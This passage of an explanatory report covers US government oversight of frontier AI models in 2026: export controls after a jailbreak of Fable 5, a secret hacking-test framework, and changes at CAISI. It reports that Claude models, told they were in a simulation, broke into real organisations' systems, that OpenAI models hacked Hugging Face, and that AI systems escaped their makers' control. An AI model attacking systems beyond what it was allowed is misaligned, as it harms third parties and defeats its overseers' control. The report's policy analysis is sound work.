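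It named AISI in that statement but not CAISI. The system card has sections on AISI's tests of the model's hacking ability and of its safeguards, but no section for CAISI. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have tested the old safeguards before the launch or during the talks after 12 June.

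CAISI probably did see the models early. It had an agreement with Anthropic for that purpose, and some part of the US government had tested the safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also pointed to CAISI when a House committee asked him in July who had assessed the risks. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). But the letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, so any assessment of the jailbreak itself must have been very quick. CAISI hasn't published one, and its opinion of the safeguards is public only because Anthropic reported it.

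### The legal power behind the letter

The Commerce Department used export law, which controls what American companies may send abroad. Its export control office can privately send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

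Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* faults the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, for citing 15 C.F.R. § 744.22. That rule deals with military intelligence users from a limited set of countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from everywhere and didn't explain what military intelligence had to do with it. The department also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

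The second problem is whether using an AI model counts as an export. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the regulations require a "release" of the technology, which usually means revealing something like source code. A Fable 5 user gets answers from the model but never sees its code or weights. The department has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

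The government could reply that foreign companies can use distillation to copy much of a model from its answers, as Anthropic has often complained. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which is also possible but laborious. Under the regulations, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, so it's hard to see why giving them a model's answers should be. The government's case was probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but those employees had nothing to do with the jailbreak.

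The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put model weights on the export control list. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would scrap the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Without it, the department had to improvise restrictions a year later.

On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the letter. The department lifted the controls a week later, which made the legal question much less urgent.

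### How access came back

Anthropic's engineers spent the next two weeks working with the government and Amazon. They trained a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it lacked Fable 5's hacking safeguards, which makes sense only because Anthropic knew who those users were. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. The other Glasswing members had to wait while Anthropic discussed their access to Mythos 5 with the government.

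Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The word "approve" was surprising because the president had signed an order four weeks earlier that ruled out mandatory preclearance. In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick reportedly recorded the company's promises to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

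Anthropic published its own commitments to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend staff to government testers and set aside computing power for them. These commitments went well beyond what CAISI had announced in May. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, counted 18 days offline. Its title suggests that the firm considered the matter unsettled.

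### Tests without a rule

Anthropic had signed a testing agreement, given the government access and announced its release date. These steps did not protect it, because the agreements and the June order covered how officials would examine a model but not what would happen afterwards. The administration had reportedly told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the executive order. But the agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so the company had no framework to follow on 9 June.

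On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, and whether it had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what would persuade the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide. Most of these questions would already have had answers if there had been a rule for acting on test results.

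The hardest part of such a rule is deciding how bad a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two and perhaps high on the third, since it needed only a simple request. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible, but Anthropic drafted the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and companies that sell models shouldn't make the final decision on when one is too dangerous to sell.

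Without a rule, the government's informal wishes had great influence. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, without an export order. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

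Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July. When a congressman asked him how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. The scheme was still voluntary, but a company that stayed out now had to consider what the Commerce Department might do.

A secret letter can stop a dangerous release quickly when a slow public procedure might not, which is a real advantage if a model is about to help criminals attack a power grid. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the government couldn't have published its criteria in advance, or given Anthropic the Amazon report along with the order. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided Congress set out a clear and fair process for using it.

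The Financial Times reported that by early July the White House was hurrying to write a more systematic procedure for approving models, and that CAISI and the NSA were expected to play a crucial part in setting the standards.

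## Who has tested new models since July 2026

On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Chris Fall was resigning as director of CAISI, about three months after he took over. Axios reported that the acting head would be Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been running NIST for three weeks.

The department doesn't appear to have given a reason. One of its officials told Axios that it had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. In April, when a spokesperson presented Fall as the scientific leader CAISI needed, the department doesn't seem to have called the appointment temporary. The department expected to name a new director within weeks. By 8 November it still hadn't, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News,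 so CAISI had spent more than three months under someone who also ran a much larger agency.

### The August framework

Fall left 12 days before the 1 August deadline that Trump's June executive order had set for the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework for testing how well new models can hack. On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The White House wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation, also without details. Outsiders have had to work out the contents from the order and remarks to reporters.

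Under the order, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is above the threshold for hacking ability. If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days with it before trusted partners get it. The threshold is classified, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Unless officials have shared it with a company, the company can't tell from its own tests whether the scheme applies to its model. Axios reported that companies wanted to know early, presumably because a month of government testing could delay a launch.

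The framework is also supposed to set rules for how the government handles a model, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, the company's intellectual property, non-disclosure, and the risk that an insider steals or misuses the model. Companies probably care about these rules as much as they care about the tests, because an unreleased model is one of the most valuable things a developer owns. A government tester might leak it, or later take a job with a competitor. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April gave developers good reason to ask who else would hold their models.

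It isn't clear whether the three agencies that designed the tests also run them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, doubted that CISA could do its share. The administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, and the agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office.

The order didn't mention CAISI, but the agency seems to have become involved again. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described CAISI as having a role in the framework but didn't specify what it was. CAISI already had hacking tests and had run them on unreleased models, so the other agencies would have wasted a useful resource by ignoring it.

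The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, published an article complaining that the framework didn't seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. The article was based on leaks, but the order itself supports the complaint because the threshold covers only hacking. CAISI's separate agreements with developers partly fill this gap by allowing tests for other dangers.

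### The breaches in July

In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for people to download. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability.

SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) gives Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of what the company called a misunderstanding, the model was connected to the internet. It may have attacked real systems, mistaking them for part of the exercise.

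Trump ordered the framework and set its deadline on 2 June, before any of these breaches was public. Anthropic's disclosure came only a day or two before the deadline, too late for officials to rewrite much. Several reports nevertheless presented the framework as following the breaches. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, wrote that the White House had completed it "weeks after rogue agents broke into real companies". The breaches may have made companies more willing to cooperate, or officials more insistent, but nobody has shown that they changed the framework's contents.

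The framework, as described, also wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's accidents, which happened in the company's own tests. The government would examine a model in the last month before release, after many such tests had taken place. Preventing these accidents would take rules on how developers isolate a model while they study it, but the security rules Axios listed apply to models the government holds.

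The breaches may have had more influence on a separate, voluntary safety pact. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the pact. The Associated Press reported that the administration hadn't said how it would check whether the companies were policing themselves.

### Which companies took part

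The government hasn't published a list of the companies that have joined the framework. The best evidence is who attended staff-level meetings in Washington on 4 August, where officials went through the framework with the industry. Forlini's Fortune report, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. Forlini doesn't mention Google, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commented on a draft before the deadline, and the AI Now Institute's article counts Google among the participants. Neither account mentions xAI, which had signed an agreement with CAISI in May.

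Attending a meeting didn't commit a company to anything, and a developer could read the framework and ignore it. Meta's attendance is still notable because it had no agreement with CAISI in late June. Nvidia is a chip maker, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent supporter of open-source AI, which makes its presence less surprising. Huang had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, and sources told Axios that open-source models came up at the meetings.

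The White House called the text complete, while Forlini wrote that the companies had reviewed "the current draft" and that it was unclear whether work was still going on. Officials may have finished enough to meet the deadline and left some details for the companies to argue about.

### Whether the framework is still secret

The White House has shared the framework only with the companies involved. Three sources told Axios in August that it didn't plan to release the text (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

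There's a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the United States. That argument doesn't apply to the notice period, the confidentiality rules or the method of choosing trusted partners, which nobody could use to hack a power station. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

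Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (The Next Web, 9 September) that a coalition from left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A company that knows the procedure can plan its next model around it, while a start-up that missed the preview may not find out what officials expect until it has a model to release. CBS News confirmed the next day that the White House still hadn't published the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

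On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued ONCD, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group had asked in August for information about the framework, its legal authority and the companies taking part. The group also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply during the case.

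Protect Democracy argued that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release their products, and to which customers, without any legal authority. If the framework is voluntary, the government needs little authority to run it. The group's argument is much stronger if companies feel they have no choice. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 in June, and the export control chief's warning a month later to companies that didn't follow the framework, gave them good reason to feel that way.

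Protect Democracy, which had not seen the text either, also described the framework as covering models whose developers don't release their code. If that's right, the framework leaves out the models that nobody can recall after release and whose safeguards are easiest to remove. Open-source developers seem to have played a small part in August, which would fit this description.

The lawsuit produced an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, which appeared by early November, reports that ONCD nonetheless sent Protect Democracy a letter declining to hand over key documents about the framework. The framework is the main American procedure for testing hacking models, and as of early December, four months after officials finished it, the White House doesn't appear to have published it.

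### American testers before British ones

In August nobody would say whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. A Politico report on 24 September partly answered the question: ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

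A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that "they're American companies". The second, similar to Anthropic's reason for Project Glasswing, was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. A new model may find flaws in software that American agencies use, and the agencies would prefer to fix those flaws before another country, even a close ally, learns of them.

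The official also said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it in April, when the Treasury and other agencies were still trying to get access, and it tested Fable 5 before the launch in June. The policy could have existed then if CAISI always went first, but it didn't stop AISI from testing models before their release.

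By September, Anthropic hadn't given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to reach more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute didn't have access.

ONCD had asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. The delay meant that American organisations were using Mythos 5.1 before AISI could examine it, so anything AISI found would come too late to change that first release. It isn't clear whether AISI has since received the model, or whether OpenAI has also held models back. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House didn't reply to Bloomberg.

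The reported request covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Microsoft are also American companies with AISI agreements, so the first reason would apply equally to them.

The public loses more from this than the British government does. AISI, unlike CAISI, had published detailed results on Mythos Preview. If AISI sees American models late or not at all, and CAISI keeps its results private, outsiders have to rely on the developers and the private testers those developers choose. AISI can still examine Chinese models with published weights, such as Kimi K3.

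### A new name and new supervisors

By 12 October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second new name in less than a year and a half. The date of the change isn't clear. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

On the same day, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary of the story. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the head of ONCD. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

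A senior Commerce Department official gave a friendlier account, saying Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISI jointly six months earlier. That would have been around mid-April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and at about the time of Collin Burns's brief tenure as director. The account is hard to reconcile with the fight in May between Cairncross's office and the Commerce Department over who should do the testing. Perhaps Lutnick made the offer and it didn't work, which would explain the White House official's complaint about coordination. Each account also favors the official's own side.

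The intelligence agencies also gained some influence that month. Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America's lead in AI. The appointment put the head of the intelligence agencies above much of the government's work on AI, though it did not create the intelligence-run testing centre ONCD had wanted in May.

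The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it didn't name. Its sources were two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. They may have been describing the plan that The Information reported, or a looser arrangement that covered more people.

Critics fear that political appointees will interfere with the results. The Associated Press described worries that officials might alter or play down findings on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work.

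The administration has fought Anthropic in court, so it might also be tempted to interfere in the other direction and make the company's model look worse than a rival's. Protect Democracy raised a similar concern when it argued for publishing the framework. No evidence has come out that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. But CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change.

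CAISI has never had the legal protection that a court or a central bank has, although the Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, had already rewritten its mission before the move. The move changes which political appointees the testers answer to.

Where the testers work can still matter. A tester at NIST takes an awkward result to an agency whose main business is measurement, while one in the White House would take it to people who also negotiate with the companies. Cairncross took part in the April talks over Mythos, and his office held the August meeting on the framework. An informal arrangement makes this problem worse, because there may be no record of who asked for a change.

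Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since officials might have handled the Fable 5 jailbreak more carefully in June with an experienced tester present. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, though that doesn't mean it favoured moving staff to the White House.

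The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. It didn't explain how CAISI's testers would be free to report bad news. The remark about coordination in October came closer, but it was an argument for efficiency.

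### Looking for the May agreements in use

Seven months after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, no one seems to have publicly confirmed that CAISI has used them to test a new model. There also appear to be no reports that CAISI's testing changed a release from any of the three companies.

There have been plenty of models to test. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of short documents on how the company built and evaluated each model, lists 12 Gemini entries published or updated between 19 May and 5 November. Several are for image or audio models unlikely to interest a hacking expert, but two of the releases were clearly relevant to security.

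One was Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model that Google trained to find and fix software flaws. Forlini wrote that, on 21 July, Google said it had made the model available to the government ahead of release. *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Google's announcement that day, said that governments and other trusted partners would soon get exclusive access through a pilot programme, to give defenders a head start. It presented governments as users of the model and didn't mention CAISI or any government test. Officials may also have tested the model for dangers, but early access to a security tool doesn't show that they did.

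Google said in the same post that it was testing a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, with partners and would make it widely available when it was ready. The index has no entry for that model, most likely because Google moved on to Gemini 4, which it was already training in July. Nothing public suggests that government testers influenced this.

The other was Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship. Kanchwala reports in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google gave it to trusted defenders first, with paying customers to follow and no date for a general launch. The August framework would have developers release powerful hacking models in a similar order. But Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to defenders first in April, and Google had planned the same for Flash Cyber before the framework was finished, so Google could have chosen this approach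 without government prompting.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on independent external safety testing, including tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. External testing alone doesn't show that Google used its agreement with CAISI, because it was already giving outside testers access to its models in 2025.

The government's influence is much easier to see at the two companies that had agreements before May. The government shaped the return of Fable 5 and the staggered release of GPT-5.6, which came out on 9 July, and was involved in deciding who could use Mythos 5.1. CAISI did not publish a test that explained any of these decisions.

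The lack of public evidence isn't strong evidence that CAISI left the newer agreements unused, because the public record would look much the same if CAISI had tested every important Google, Microsoft and xAI model since the spring. CAISI had published few of its evaluations even before officials told it to stop in June, and no terms made public require the companies to say who tested their models. Any of the three companies could clear this up for its own models by naming CAISI in a model card, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.
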